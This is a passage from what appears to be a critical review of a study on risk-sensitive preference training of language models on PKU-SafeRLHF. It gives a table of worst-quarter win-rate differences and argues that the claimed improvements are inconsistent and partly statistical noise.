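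The models started from the same fine-tuned base and were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and harm separately. A response won only if the judge preferred it and it was safer than the opponent's. The eight opponents were five versions of the base model with different amounts of randomness and three unrelated models. Horwitz and colleagues calculated the average win rate on the worst quarter and the worst eighth of each set of 100 prompts.

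The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each win rate on the worst quarter and that of the strongest model trained without a risk measure. All rows use this same baseline, so the row marked "different optimiser" reflects the change of optimiser as well as the risk measure. "Conflict" prompts are those where the safer response was not the preferred one.

| Training | Random prompts | Conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
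|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, $\tau = 5$ | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Tilt, $\tau = 10$ | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Tilt, $\tau = 5$, different optimiser | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Only the tilt with $\tau = 10$ improved all four sets. Seven of the 20 changes are negative, which does not fit the paper's claim that risk-sensitive training is better across the board. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the best model won 37.1 ± 9.5% of the time and the neutral model 27.1 ± 12.3%. That eighth is only 12 or 13 of 100 prompts, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Training on a more extreme tail of opponent responses did not improve results on those prompts, where the model trained on the worst 12.5% of responses won 30.8% of the time and the one trained on the worst 25%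 won 36.8%.

Picking out the worst prompts after the test also makes the tail look worse than it is. If a model had a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, and each prompt's win rate came from eight independent comparisons, the worst quarter of prompts would show a win rate of about 38% by chance, or 64% of the average. In the experiment, this ratio was 66% for the neutral model and 70% for the best risk-sensitive one. The calculation is only a rough guide because the eight opponents differ in strength, but it suggests that much of the measured tail could be noise. Repeating every comparison several times, or choosing the worst prompts on one set of responses and scoring them on another, would show which prompts are hard and which scored badly by chance.

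The risk measure and the test also cover different tails. Training protected a model against the opponent's strongest responses to a given prompt, while the test measured its results on the prompts where it did worst. The framework allows a risk measure over prompts, but the main experiments did not use one. A related variant gave more weight to the groups of prompts with the worst results, similar to the group method for DPO, but it was less stable across the four sets than the risk-sensitive games.

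The most relevant measurement for the tail over outputs is how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary in quality. This variance was three to five times lower after risk-sensitive training than in the base model, and also lower than in neutral models. Less variation makes a rare bad response less likely on prompts the model usually handles well, but if the usual response is harmful, it only makes the harm more predictable.
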